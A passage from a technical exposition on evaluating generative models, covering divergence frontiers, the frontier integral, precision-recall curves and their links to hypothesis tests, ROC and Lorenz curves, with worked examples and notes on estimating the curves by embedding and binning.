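Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that practitioners have preferred single numbers to whole precision-recall curves, partly for simplicity. The same preference has produced several summaries of the divergence frontier. One is the area under a rescaled version of the curve, which is how MAUVE works. Another, from Liu and colleagues, uses the weighted sum in the last column of the table:

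L_λ = λ KL(P‖R_λ) + (1−λ) KL(Q‖R_λ)

Statisticians call L_λ the skew Jensen-Shannon divergence. At λ = 1/2 it is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.176 in the example. To avoid having to choose λ, Liu and colleagues average L_λ over all values and double the result, which gives the frontier integral:

FI = 2 ∫ L_λ dλ, with λ running from 0 to 1

The integral has a simple form for each outcome. Write p, q and r for the probabilities of one outcome under P, Q and R_λ. Its contribution to L_λ is

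λ p ln p + (1−λ) q ln q − r ln r

where 0 ln 0 counts as zero. The first two terms integrate to ½ p ln p and ½ q ln q. For the last term, r moves in a straight line from q to p as λ goes from 0 to 1, so we can integrate over r instead:

∫ r ln r dλ = (p² ln p − q² ln q) / (2(p − q)) − (p + q)/4

After doubling and collecting terms, the outcome's contribution to the frontier integral is

(p + q)/2 − ( pq / (p − q) ) ln(p/q)

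If p = q, the contribution is zero. If either probability is zero, the second term vanishes and the contribution is half of the other probability. The frontier integral is therefore half of the invented mass plus half of the omitted mass, plus a positive amount wherever p and q differ within their shared support.

| Outcome | P | Q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
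| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Sum | | | 0.254 |

The score lies between 0 and 1 because the first terms in the formula add up to 1 over all outcomes, and the second term can only reduce an outcome's contribution. The score reaches 1 when P and Q have no overlap. The length of the frontier would be a less convenient summary, because Liu and colleagues prove that it is at least (KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P))/√2, which is often infinite.

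However, p and q play identical roles in the formula, so the frontier integral is symmetric. For pure omission, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (1, 0), it is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. Swapping P and Q, so that half of the model's output is invented, gives the same value. The frontier integral, like FID, therefore can't distinguish omission from invention, although the full curve can.

### Which number measures which cost

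To recover the direction, we need to know which divergence goes with which cost, and published papers match them in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues use KL(Q‖R) for the type I cost and KL(P‖R) for the type II cost. So do Pillutla and colleagues in the paper that introduced MAUVE, where they call KL(Q‖R_λ) the "soft" type I error. Djolonga and colleagues reverse these labels. They write of the inclusive frontier that "the distance between P and R should measure the loss in precision", which is a type I cost, and they assign the distance between Q and R to the loss in recall.

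Pure omission is a good test, because its type I cost is zero. The equal mixture is R = (0.75, 0.25), so

KL(Q‖R) = ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144

The supposed type I value is exactly twice the type II value, although every sample the model produces is realistic. The labels of Djolonga and colleagues put the two costs in the right order, but they still imply a precision loss of 0.144 when there is none.

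The effect also appears when a model omits less than half of the data. If a model omits 10% of the real data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, then at λ = 1/2, KL(Q‖R) is 0.051 and KL(P‖R) is 0.021. If the model instead covers all the real data but fills 10% of its output with nonsense, the two values swap.

Liu and colleagues justify their choice by noting that KL(Q‖R) is large if an outcome is likely under Q but unlikely under R. This is true of KL in general, but R_λ contains a share 1−λ of Q, so anything the model often produces can't be very unlikely under R_λ unless λ is close to 1. For moderate λ, KL(Q‖R_λ) mostly reflects how much of R_λ's mass lies on real data that the model doesn't produce.

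Liu and colleagues introduce the type I and type II labels with an R that is uniform over the union of the supports. In the example with even distributions, which has eight real kinds, six model kinds and nine kinds in total, KL(Q‖R) is ln(9/6), or 0.405, and KL(P‖R) is ln(9/8), or 0.118. KL(Q‖R) depends only on how many of the nine kinds the model omits. If the model drew evenly from all eight real kinds and 92 invented ones, R would equal Q and KL(Q‖R) would be zero, although 92% of the output would be invented.

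We can use the constants in the appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper to work out where along the curve each label applies. They are the penalties per unit of invented and omitted mass, defined as in the earlier table of f-divergences.

| Divergence | Per unit of invented mass | Per unit of omitted mass |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖R_λ) | ln(1/(1−λ)) − λ | λ |
| KL(P‖R_λ) | 1 − λ | ln(1/λ) − (1 − λ) |

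At λ = 1/2, the penalty in KL(Q‖R) is 0.193 for invention and 0.5 for omission, and these values are swapped in KL(P‖R). In the five-outcome example, the omitted outcomes therefore contribute 0.150 of the 0.191 in KL(Q‖R), and the invented outcome contributes 0.100 of the 0.161 in KL(P‖R).

Setting the two penalties equal shows that KL(Q‖R_λ) penalises invention more than omission only when λ is above about 0.8, and that KL(P‖R_λ) penalises omission more than invention only when λ is below about 0.2. Liu and colleagues' labels fit these two ranges, and Djolonga and colleagues' labels fit the range between them.

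### What happens at the ends

As λ approaches 1, R_λ approaches P, so KL(Q‖R_λ) approaches KL(Q‖P), the one-way measure of the type I cost, and KL(P‖R_λ) goes to zero. As λ approaches 0, R_λ approaches Q, so KL(P‖R_λ) approaches KL(P‖Q), the one-way measure of the type II cost, and KL(Q‖R_λ) goes to zero.

For pure omission, the two divergences are −ln(1 − λ/2) and −½ ln(λ(2 − λ)), which give the following values.

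| λ | KL(Q‖R_λ) | KL(P‖R_λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.959 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.830 |
| 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.598 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.683 | 0.00005 |

The pair at λ = 0.01 looks like a model with a large type II cost and almost no type I cost, which is correct. The pair at λ = 0.99 looks like the opposite, but it describes the same model. Every frontier has a zero at each end, so a zero at one end is not by itself informative about the model.

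For pure omission, KL(P‖R_λ) grows without bound as λ approaches 0, but KL(Q‖R_λ) never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, as λ approaches 1. That 0.693 is the same leak we found in KL(Q‖P), so moving to the end of the curve doesn't remove it.

The rate of growth is more informative than the value. In the five-outcome example,

KL(Q‖R_λ) = 0.2 ln(1/(1−λ)) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(0.5 − 0.1λ))

The second part levels off at about 0.11 as λ approaches 1, so the first part determines the growth. Its coefficient, 0.2, is the invented mass. For example, KL(Q‖R_λ) rises from 1.031 at λ = 0.99 to 1.493 at λ = 0.999. Dividing the rise by ln 10 gives 0.2005, close to the type I cost of 0.2. As λ approaches 0, KL(P‖R_λ) grows as 0.3 ln(1/λ), where 0.3 is the type II cost. For pure omission, the same method gives a type I cost of zero and a type II cost of 0.5.

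This method works only when we know P and Q exactly. If we replaced the zeros in the five-outcome example with probabilities of 0.001, both divergences would eventually stop growing, at the one-way values of 1.16 and 1.42. The ends of the curve are also the hardest parts to estimate from samples.

Pillutla and colleagues compare nucleus sampling with ancestral sampling, which draws each token from the network's probabilities without excluding any. They generate text both ways with a small version of Grover, a language model for news articles, and conclude from the resulting curves that nucleus sampling has a slightly smaller type I error and a larger type II error.

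That conclusion is plausible, because nucleus sampling makes some human text impossible to generate. The curves support it if the differences appear near their ends. At λ = 1/2, however, a smaller KL(Q‖R) and a larger KL(P‖R) would support the opposite conclusion. If both kinds of error are small and the rest of the text has the right proportions, then with penalties of 0.193 and 0.5, only an increase in invention and a decrease in omission could produce both changes.

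### The exclusive frontier

The exclusive frontier handles pure omission without these difficulties. R has to stay within the overlap of P and Q, which contains only the first outcome, so R = (1, 0) is the only choice. The loss in precision, KL(R‖Q), is then 0, and the loss in recall, KL(R‖P), is ln 2. The frontier is therefore a single point with no type I cost and a substantial type II cost. For pure invention, the two values are swapped.

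In the five-outcome example, R can put probability only on outcomes 1 and 2. The table shows the two ends of the frontier and the geometric mixture with equal weights.

| R | KL(R‖Q) | KL(R‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Q restricted to the overlap | 0.223 | 0.363 |
| Geometric mixture, λ = 1/2 | 0.225 | 0.358 |
| P restricted to the overlap | 0.229 | 0.357 |

The whole frontier is tiny, and the type II cost is higher than the type I cost at every point on it, consistent with the supports. The smallest value in each column is the negative logarithm of support-based precision or recall, −ln 0.8 or −ln 0.7. Siry and colleagues show the same separation on the precision-recall curve.

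The ends become unreliable again if P and Q have the same support. Suppose the model in the omission example produces the second outcome once in a thousand samples, so Q = (0.999, 0.001). R can now equal P, and at that end of the frontier KL(R‖Q) is KL(P‖Q), or 2.76. This counts as a loss in precision, but it arises because the model rarely produces the second outcome, which is an omission. The geometric mixture with equal weights gives a much better description, with a loss in precision of 0.08 and a loss in recall of 0.56. So the middle of the exclusive frontier is a better guide to the two costs than its ends, whereas the labels of Liu and colleagues work best at the ends of the inclusive frontier.

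### Safe comparisons on the inclusive frontier

A single pair of values from the inclusive frontier is not a pair of costs, whichever labels we use. Comparisons that use more of the curve are safer. If two models are compared against the same P and the first model's frontier lies closer to the origin along its whole length, the first model has no more invented mass and no more omitted mass than the second. This is because L_λ, the smallest weighted sum anywhere on the frontier, must be lower for the first model at every λ. Invented mass dominates L_λ when λ is close to 1, and omitted mass dominates it when λ is close to 0.

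Liu and colleagues observed this pattern during training. They computed frontiers for StyleGAN2, an image generator they trained on CIFAR-10, and for a small GPT-2 language model they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. In both cases, the final model's frontier was closer to the origin than the frontiers from the start of training and from partway through. They concluded that the final model lost less of both precision and recall, which is a safe conclusion about the distributions they compared, apart from estimation error.

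If two frontiers cross, neither model is better for every weighting, and L_λ can help to show why. It penalizes each unit of invented mass by (1−λ) ln(1/(1−λ)) and each unit of omitted mass by λ ln(1/λ), so omission counts for more whenever λ is below 1/2. For pure omission, L_λ is 0.203 at λ = 0.25 and 0.142 at λ = 0.75, and for pure invention these values are reversed. In the five-outcome example, where the model omits more than it invents, they are 0.149 and 0.136. Comparing the two values correctly identifies the larger cost in all three cases, but differences within the shared support also affect L_λ, so a small gap is weak evidence about which cost is larger.

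## Precision-recall curves and the link to hypothesis tests

The precision-recall curve also compares P and Q through a third distribution, but it uses shares of probability instead of divergences. In the five-outcome example, it was unclear whether a difference between P and Q inside their shared support is a loss of precision or a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues introduced the curve to settle this question. They allow both readings, and every compromise between them, and plot the results.

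### A shared component

Suppose we can write P and Q as mixtures with one ingredient in common, a distribution μ:

P = β μ + (1 − β) ν_P

Q = α μ + (1 − α) ν_Q

If such a split exists, Sajjadi and colleagues say Q has precision α at recall β. Precision is the shared component's weight in the model's output, and recall is its weight in the real data. The leftover ν_Q is the part of the output they regard as noise, and ν_P is the part of the real data the model misses.

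Many splits are usually possible. In the five-outcome example, P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.2), so μ can give probability only to outcomes 1 and 2. Their proportions in μ could match those in P or those in Q.

| Proportions of μ | Precision | Recall | Left over in Q | Left over in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in P (4 to 3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 of outcome 1, 0.2 of outcome 5 | 0.2 of outcome 3, 0.1 of outcome 4 |
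| As in Q (5 to 3) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 of outcome 5 | 0.06 of outcome 2, 0.2 of outcome 3, 0.1 of outcome 4 |

If we use P's proportions, the model's surplus of outcome 1 counts as noise and lowers precision by 0.1. The same mismatch appears as a shortage of outcome 2 if we use Q's proportions instead, and it lowers recall by 0.06.

The precision-recall curve consists of the precision-recall pairs for which no other split improves both values. All of its points describe the same model. Sajjadi and colleagues contrast this with a classifier's precision-recall curve, where each point corresponds to a different decision threshold and so a different classifier.

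When recall is exactly zero, the condition on P is empty, so choosing μ = Q would give any model a precision of 1, even one that produces only gibberish. Siry and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier general definition and removed it by requiring μ to stay within the supports of both P and Q.

### The formulas

To find the best pairs, fix the ratio t = α/β, which we can call the exchange rate. The shared component can't use more of an outcome than each distribution contains, so αμ(x) ≤ Q(x) and βμ(x) ≤ P(x). Multiplying the second inequality by t gives αμ(x) ≤ tP(x). Therefore αμ(x) is at most the smaller of tP(x) and Q(x). Since μ adds up to one, summing over all outcomes gives

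precision(t) = Σ min( t P(x), Q(x) )

recall(t) = precision(t) / t

Choosing μ proportional to min(tP, Q) reaches this limit, so the formulas give the best pair for each t. On a graph with recall on the horizontal axis, the pair lies on a line through the origin with slope t. Sajjadi and colleagues trace the curve by rotating this line in equal steps from nearly horizontal to nearly vertical.

In the five-outcome example, precision and recall are both 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 at t = 1. At t = 1.25, precision is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and recall is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. Between these values of t, precision is 0.4t + 0.3. As t decreases below 1, recall stays at 0.7 while precision drops, and as t increases above 1.25, precision stays at 0.8 while recall drops.

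The highest precision on the curve, 0.8, is the share of Q inside the support of P, and the highest recall, 0.7, is the share of P inside the support of Q. Sajjadi and colleagues prove that these two equalities always hold. No single t gives both values here, so the curve does not reach (0.8, 0.7), because the model has the wrong proportions of outcomes 1 and 2.

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, which gives the total-variation form:

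precision(t) = (t + 1)/2 − ½ Σ | t P(x) − Q(x) |

At t = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation distance, which is 0.3 in the example.

We can also write the formulas as losses:

1 − precision(t) = Σ max( 0, Q(x) − t P(x) )

1 − recall(t) = Σ max( 0, P(x) − Q(x)/t )

The loss of precision counts only outcomes that the model produces more than t times as often as they occur in reality, and only the excess beyond that limit. Raising t excludes larger surpluses, until only invented mass remains. Lowering t excludes larger shortfalls from the loss of recall, until only omitted mass remains. The loss of recall at t = 1/N is closely related to the coverage profile Cov_N. Both measure real data that the model underweights by a factor of N or more, but Cov_N counts all of that data's mass, while the loss of recall counts only the excess beyond the limit, so Cov_N is always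 at least as large.

*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, notes that precision and recall are special cases of f-divergences. For t ≥ 1, the loss of precision has f(u) = max(0, 1 − tu), with u = P/Q as before. It assigns a penalty of 1 per unit of invented mass and 0 per unit of omitted mass. For t ≤ 1, the loss of recall reverses these penalties. All the f-divergences in the earlier table penalize both kinds of error.

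### Omission and invention come apart

For pure omission, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (1, 0), precision is the smaller of 0.5t and 1.

| t | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The curve is a rectangle with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.5, so the maximum values correctly give a type I cost of zero and a type II cost of 0.5. KL(Q‖P) gave the same model a type I cost of 0.69 for its surplus of the first outcome, but on this curve that surplus stops counting once t reaches 2.

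Swapping P and Q swaps precision and recall, so the curve for pure invention has its corner at precision 0.5 and recall 1. But at t = 1, both models have precision and recall of 0.5, because total variation is symmetric. A precision of 0.5 at t = 1 therefore doesn't mean that half the samples are unrealistic, and we need the rest of the curve to tell the two failures apart.

The curve is a rectangle whenever the model has the right proportions within the shared support. This applies to the CIFAR-10 experiment in which P had five classes of photographs and the models with four and six classes had similar FIDs. In theory, the four-class model has its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.8, and the six-class model has its corner at precision 0.83 and recall 1. In the curves that Sajjadi and colleagues estimated from the photographs, dropping classes also lowered recall and adding them lowered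 precision.

### Each point as the error of a test

Simon, Webster and Rabin give a second interpretation of the curve in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a sample from P or from Q, then show the sample to a test that must guess whether it is real or generated. The test can make two kinds of mistake, and we can add up their rates with a weight of t on the first:

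t × (share of real samples it calls generated) + (share of generated samples it calls real)

Each outcome x adds one term to this sum. If the test labels x as generated, it misclassifies the real samples with that outcome, which adds tP(x). If it labels x as real, it misclassifies the generated ones, which adds Q(x). The best test minimizes each term, so it labels x as real when tP(x) ≥ Q(x) and as generated otherwise. Its total is Σ min(tP(x), Q(x)), which is the formula for precision. The precision at each point on the curve is therefore the smallest weighted error any test can achieve, and recall is that error divided by t.

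Statisticians call this best test a likelihood-ratio test because it depends only on the ratio of Q(x) to P(x). No other test can have a lower rate of one error without a higher rate of the other, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

In the five-outcome example at t = 1, the test classifies outcomes 1 and 5 as generated and the others as real. It misclassifies 40% of real samples (all those with outcome 1) and 30% of generated ones (all those with outcome 2), so the two error rates sum to 0.7. At t = 1.25, it classifies only outcome 5 as generated. It then misclassifies no real samples but 80% of generated ones, so the sum is 0.8.

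No other test gives a smaller sum. A test that guessed at random would have error rates of 50% and 50%, and we would report a precision of 1 at t = 1 for every model. Simon and colleagues estimate the curve by training a classifier to separate real from generated samples. If the classifier is worse than the best possible test, the estimates of both precision and recall will be too high, apart from sampling error.

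The shared name makes it easy to confuse the model's precision-recall curve with that of the test itself, a mistake Siry and colleagues warn against. In classification, precision is the share of items labelled positive that are positive. The test for t = 1.25 accepts all real samples and 80% of generated ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision as a classifier is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and its recall is 1, but the corresponding point on the model's curve is (0.8, 0.64).

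### Testing errors and the two costs

The type I and type II costs are the success rates of the best tests at the two extremes of testing, where a test may make only one kind of mistake. In the five-outcome example, the best test that never labels a real sample as generated detects the 20% of generated samples that have outcome 5 and misses the rest. That 20% is the type I cost. The best test that never labels a generated sample as real identifies the 30% of real samples that have outcome 3 or 4, and that 30% is the type II cost.

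High error rates are desirable here, unlike in most hypothesis testing, because a good model makes it hard for the test to tell P from Q. If P and Q are equal, the two error rates of any test add up to 1 and both costs are zero.

The labels "type I" and "type II" can also switch places, because authors choose different default assumptions. Simon and colleagues assume by default that a sample is real, whereas *PacGAN* (2017), a paper on preventing mode dropping in GANs, assumes that it is generated.

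| Mistake | Default "real" | Default "generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a real sample generated | Type I error | Type II error |
| Calling a generated sample real | Type II error | Type I error |

Under the first convention, the type I cost equals one minus a type II error rate, and under the second it equals one minus a type I error rate. Describing the mistake is therefore safer than relying on the label "type I" or "type II".

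The test classifies one sample at a time, and its ideal version assumes both distributions are known. Two-sample tests in statistics instead use many samples to check whether P and Q are equal.

Liu and colleagues based L_λ, their weighted sum of KL divergences, on an analogy with hypothesis testing, where theorists often study a linear combination of the two error rates. The precision-recall curve is connected to hypothesis testing by a mathematical identity rather than an analogy.

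### ROC curves and mode collapse

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a more familiar way to show a test's errors. It plots the share of real samples the test correctly accepts against the share of generated samples it wrongly accepts, using the best test at each level of strictness.

*PacGAN* derived the same curve from a definition of mode collapse. A model has (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of outcomes contains at least δ of the real data but at most ε of the model's output. In the five-outcome example, outcomes 3 and 4 hold 0.3 of P and none of Q, so the model has (0, 0.3)-mode collapse. Mode augmentation is the reverse condition, where some set contains at least δ of Q but at most ε of P. Outcome 5 is an example, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.

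Every such set defines a test that accepts exactly the outcomes in it. This test accepts a fraction δ of the real samples and a fraction ε of the generated ones. The ROC curve is therefore the upper boundary of all the (ε, δ) pairs and the straight lines between them.

*PacGAN* illustrates the advantage of a curve over a single number with two models of a target P that is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model is uniform between 0.2 and 1, so it misses a fifth of the real data. The second covers the whole range but has a density of 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from P. However, the probability each model gives to the fifth of the real data it covers worst is zero for the first and 0.12 for the second.

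The precision-recall formulas also separate them.

| | Model that omits a fifth | Model with uneven density |
|---|---|---|
| Best precision at maximum recall | 1 at recall 0.8 | 0.6 at recall 1 |
| Point at t = 1 | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Best recall at maximum precision | 0.8 at precision 1 | 0.71 at precision 1 |

Total variation alone can also distinguish the two models if the test uses several samples from the same source at once. With five samples at a time, the distance from P rises to 0.67 for the model that omits a fifth of the data but only to 0.34 for the uneven one. *PacGAN* uses this effect in training by giving the network that judges the images several at once, which penalises mode collapse more heavily.

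### Lorenz curves and the Rényi frontier

Siry and colleagues prove that precision-recall curves, ROC curves, Lorenz curves and one of the Rényi frontiers all represent the same comparison in different ways. Economists have used the Lorenz curve since 1905 to show income inequality. They order a population from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that the poorest part receives. To compare a model with real data, we can treat the real distribution P as the population and the model's distribution Q as the income. The "poorest" outcomes are then those that the model underproduces most.

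For the five-outcome example, we add the outcomes in order of Q(x)/P(x).

| Outcomes added | Total share of P | Total share of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The Lorenz curve joins these points with straight lines. It starts with a flat stretch whose length, 0.3, is the type II cost. It ends below the top right corner, and the gap of 0.2 is the type I cost. If the model were perfect, the curve would be the diagonal. Reflecting the Lorenz curve in that diagonal gives the ROC curve.

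The relation to the precision-recall curve is less obvious. If F(s) is the height of the Lorenz curve at a share s of the real data, then

precision(t) = the minimum over s of F(s) + t(1 − s)

This is the earlier test in another form. The test accepts a share s of the real samples and rejects the remaining 1 − s, and it accepts a share F(s) of the generated samples.

Geometrically, the formula describes a ruler of slope t placed against the Lorenz curve from below. The ruler meets the right-hand edge of the graph at a height equal to the precision and crosses the horizontal axis at one minus the recall. In the example, a ruler of slope 1.25 lies along the segment from (0.6, 0.3) to (1, 0.8). It meets the right-hand edge at 0.8 and crosses the axis at 0.36, so the precision is 0.8 and the recall is 0.64.

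Because the Lorenz curve is convex, its supporting lines for all values of t determine its shape. We can therefore recover the Lorenz curve from the precision-recall curve, or the reverse, using a Legendre transform.

The link to the Rényi frontier comes from the limit on the shared component. The condition αμ(x) ≤ Q(x) must hold for every outcome, so the largest possible α is one divided by the largest value of μ(x)/Q(x). The logarithm of that largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, so

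precision = exp( −D_∞(μ‖Q) )

recall = exp( −D_∞(μ‖P) )

The shared component μ therefore has the same role as R on the exclusive frontier. Djolonga and colleagues showed this for discrete distributions, and Siry and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. With μ = (5/8, 3/8), the largest ratios are 1.25 for Q and 1.5625 for P, and their reciprocals are 0.8 and 0.64.

### Dropped, invented and reweighted modes

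Siry and colleagues use mixtures of Gaussians to show how three kinds of failure look on the curves.

| Failure | Precision-recall curve | Lorenz curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped mode | Recall never reaches 1 | Flat at the start |
| Invented mode | Precision never reaches 1 | Ends below the top right corner |
| Reweighted modes | Both can reach 1, but not together | Sags below the diagonal, with no gap at either end |

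In their example of reweighting, P and Q have peaks in the same two places but in different proportions, and one of the peaks is wider in Q. Full recall is possible only at a precision of about 0.4. Comparing the supports alone shows neither cost, yet the model is plainly wrong, and the error is visible only in the part of the curve between its two ends.

Real models can have all three problems at once. Sykes and colleagues built a test case with four well-separated Gaussian peaks in 64 dimensions.

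| Peak | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share of Q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model omits peak A, adds a peak D that is absent from the real data, and puts too many samples in B and too few in C. If we treat the peaks as four separate outcomes, the maximum recall is 0.8 and the maximum precision is 0.6. But at t = 1, precision and recall are both 0.3, because the model puts most of its realistic samples in a peak that contains little of the real data.

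### Why the end values can mislead

Many evaluators report only the ends of the curve, the maximum precision and the maximum recall, which are the support-based values from the start of the report. These values are easy to interpret, but Sykes and colleagues object that they often equal 1 for distributions that have almost nothing in common.

Gaussians are the standard example. A Gaussian that varies in every direction has positive density everywhere, so any two of them have the same support, and the maximum precision and recall are both exactly 1 however far apart their centres are. The distance does affect the middle of the curve. If both have a standard deviation of 1, precision at t = 1 is 0.62 when the centres are one unit apart and 0.13 when they are three units apart. At three units, precision reaches 0.99 only when t is about 46,000, where recall is about 0.00002.

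The same thing happens to the four-peak mixture. Strictly speaking, its maximum precision is 1, not 0.6, because the tails of P's peaks extend thinly into peak D. But the curve stays at 0.6 until t is around 10⁴⁰. The plateau therefore describes the model well, unlike the end value, which reflects only the tails.

Sykes and colleagues give an example in which P is white noise and Q always produces the same picture of a dog. White noise can take any pixel values, so the picture is in the support of P and the support formula gives a precision of 1, as if the picture were a perfectly realistic sample of white noise.

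Part of the problem is that a continuous distribution P gives zero probability to any single picture, so P and Q have no mass in common and the true precision is zero. Sykes and colleagues correct the formula by replacing the support of P with the "co-support", roughly the region where P and Q both have mass. But adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the dog gives Q a positive density everywhere, and the corrected maximum precision jumps from 0 to 1, although the picture looks the same.

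Simon and colleagues note that even the best image generators of 2019 left small artefacts, such as blur or structured noise. A perfect test could use these artefacts to identify every generated image from its raw pixels, and the whole precision-recall curve would shrink to the origin. To avoid this, they compare embeddings instead of pixels, so that the test has to rely on differences that matter for the task, such as the features of a face.

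Sykes and colleagues conclude that the end values are poor targets for an evaluation, and they recommend estimating the whole curve and then summarising it if necessary. One reason is that the end values do not reflect how P and Q distribute their mass within the shared support. Another is that they depend on the tails, which samples rarely reach.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues disagree, arguing that the classic definition, which uses only the end values, is "sufficient" for separating sample quality from coverage. This holds for pure omission and pure invention, where each cost is one minus the corresponding end value, but not for two Gaussians, whose exact end values give no information about either cost.

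In practice, though, evaluators estimate the supports from nearby samples, which leaves out most of the tails. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* found experimentally that nearest-neighbour estimates of the supports make the scores sensitive to differences in probability mass that, by definition, shouldn't affect them. The estimates can therefore be more informative than the quantities they estimate, but we can't tell from the definition what they measure.

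The whole curve can also show where one model is better than another. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained small diffusion models on points arranged in eight clusters around a ring. They compared networks with one, two, four and eight blocks of layers, training each design 30 times from different random starting points. The curves varied least between runs for the two-block and four-block designs. In separate tests at each level of recall, the four-block design had significantly higher precision than the two-block design across 44.2% of the curve.

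## Estimating the curves from finite samples

The curves assume that we know the probabilities under P and Q, but an evaluator has only samples, such as 5,000 texts by people and 5,000 by a model. Almost no long text occurs twice, so counting exact matches would give nearly every model a precision and recall of zero. Evaluators therefore count groups of similar samples instead. The usual procedure, which Sajjadi and colleagues used for precision-recall curves and Pillutla and colleagues for divergence frontiers, has four steps:

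1. An encoder, usually a pretrained network, turns each text or image into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings of both samples together into k bins. The most common one, k-means, finds k centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest.
3. The evaluator counts the samples in each bin. The share of real samples in a bin estimates its probability under P, and the share of generated samples estimates its probability under Q.
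4. The formulas for discrete distributions then give the curve.

The first three steps can all distort the result.

### The choice of encoder

If two samples have the same embedding, no later step can separate them. Pillutla and colleagues demonstrate this with GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. They represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which doesn't change when the words are shuffled. Human texts with their words in random order would therefore look like perfect human writing. Embeddings from the language model GPT-2 did reveal the shuffling.

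In theory, embedding can never increase an f-divergence, and it leaves the divergence unchanged if every outcome gets its own vector. In practice, the next step merges nearby vectors, so the encoder also has to place samples far apart when they differ in ways that matter.

Even so, GloVe worked well on the models that Pillutla and colleagues tested. They ranked eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding method by how close the output was to human text, then compared the ranking with people's judgements of how human-like the texts were. The rank correlation was 0.93 when they measured closeness with GloVe and 0.86 with GPT-2 embeddings, but at most 0.50 with two methods that compare strings of tokens directly. None of the eight combinations shuffled its words, so GloVe's insensitivity to word order did not matter in this test.

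An encoder might also favour text from its own model. The same researchers checked this with news articles by GPT-2 and Grover, using each model in turn as the encoder. Grover's articles scored as closer to real news with both encoders, and the two encoders' rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

Inception, the classifier behind FID, was long the standard encoder for images. In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared scores based on Inception with human judgements of image fidelity. According to Pillutla and colleagues, the study found that diffusion models scored much worse than GANs in Inception's embedding space, although the diffusion models' images were as good or better in fidelity and diversity. Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, because it did not have this bias.

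However, DINOv2 doesn't always favour diffusion models. Pillutla and colleagues used it to compare faces from StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, with faces from NCSN++, a diffusion model. On MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, the GAN scored 0.98 and the diffusion model 0.65. The diffusion model's faces had visible flaws, such as mismatched eyes, so its lower score was consistent with the image quality in this case.

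Sykes and colleagues compared encoders again in 2025. They reduced the variety of StyleGAN's faces by moving its internal variables towards their average, and tracked how the precision-recall curves changed. VGG, an older image classifier, gave very similar results with random and trained weights, and both were similar to DINOv2. Sykes and colleagues suggest that a random network might even be preferable, since it carries no bias from a training set. But reducing variety this way changes the whole image, and a random network may be less sensitive to small flaws that people notice at once.

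### Binning makes the distributions look closer

Binning can hide differences between distributions. In the five-outcome example, P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0.2). Outcome 3 has a probability of 0.2 under P and zero under Q, and outcome 5 has the reverse. A bin containing both outcomes has a probability of 0.2 under each distribution, so P and Q appear to agree there.

| | No merging | 3 and 5 merged | 3 and 4 merged |
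|---|---|---|---|
| Type I cost | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Type II cost | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Precision and recall at t = 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Frontier integral | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.254 |

Merging outcomes 3 and 4 makes no difference, because the model produces neither. In general, merging two outcomes makes no difference if the ratio P/Q is the same for both.

Merging outcomes into bins never makes the distributions look further apart. For the precision-recall curve, this is because precision is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of tP and Q, and the smaller of two sums is never less than the sum of the smaller terms. Djolonga and colleagues prove the same for inclusive and exclusive frontiers of every Rényi order. Curves computed from the true bin probabilities are therefore at least as good as the real ones, however we choose the bins.

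The ideal bins would group outcomes with similar ratios P/Q. Liu and colleagues use such bins to prove that the binning error can shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of bins. For the frontier integral, the constants in Pillutla and colleagues' version of this result imply that some set of 500 bins has a binning error of at most 0.004.

Constructing these bins requires knowing P/Q, which is what we are trying to learn about. K-means instead groups samples with similar embeddings. A normal face and one with a slightly misplaced eye may have similar embeddings, although the first is common in real data and the second almost never occurs. If they fall into the same bin, the flaw no longer counts towards the type I cost.

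### Small samples make them look further apart

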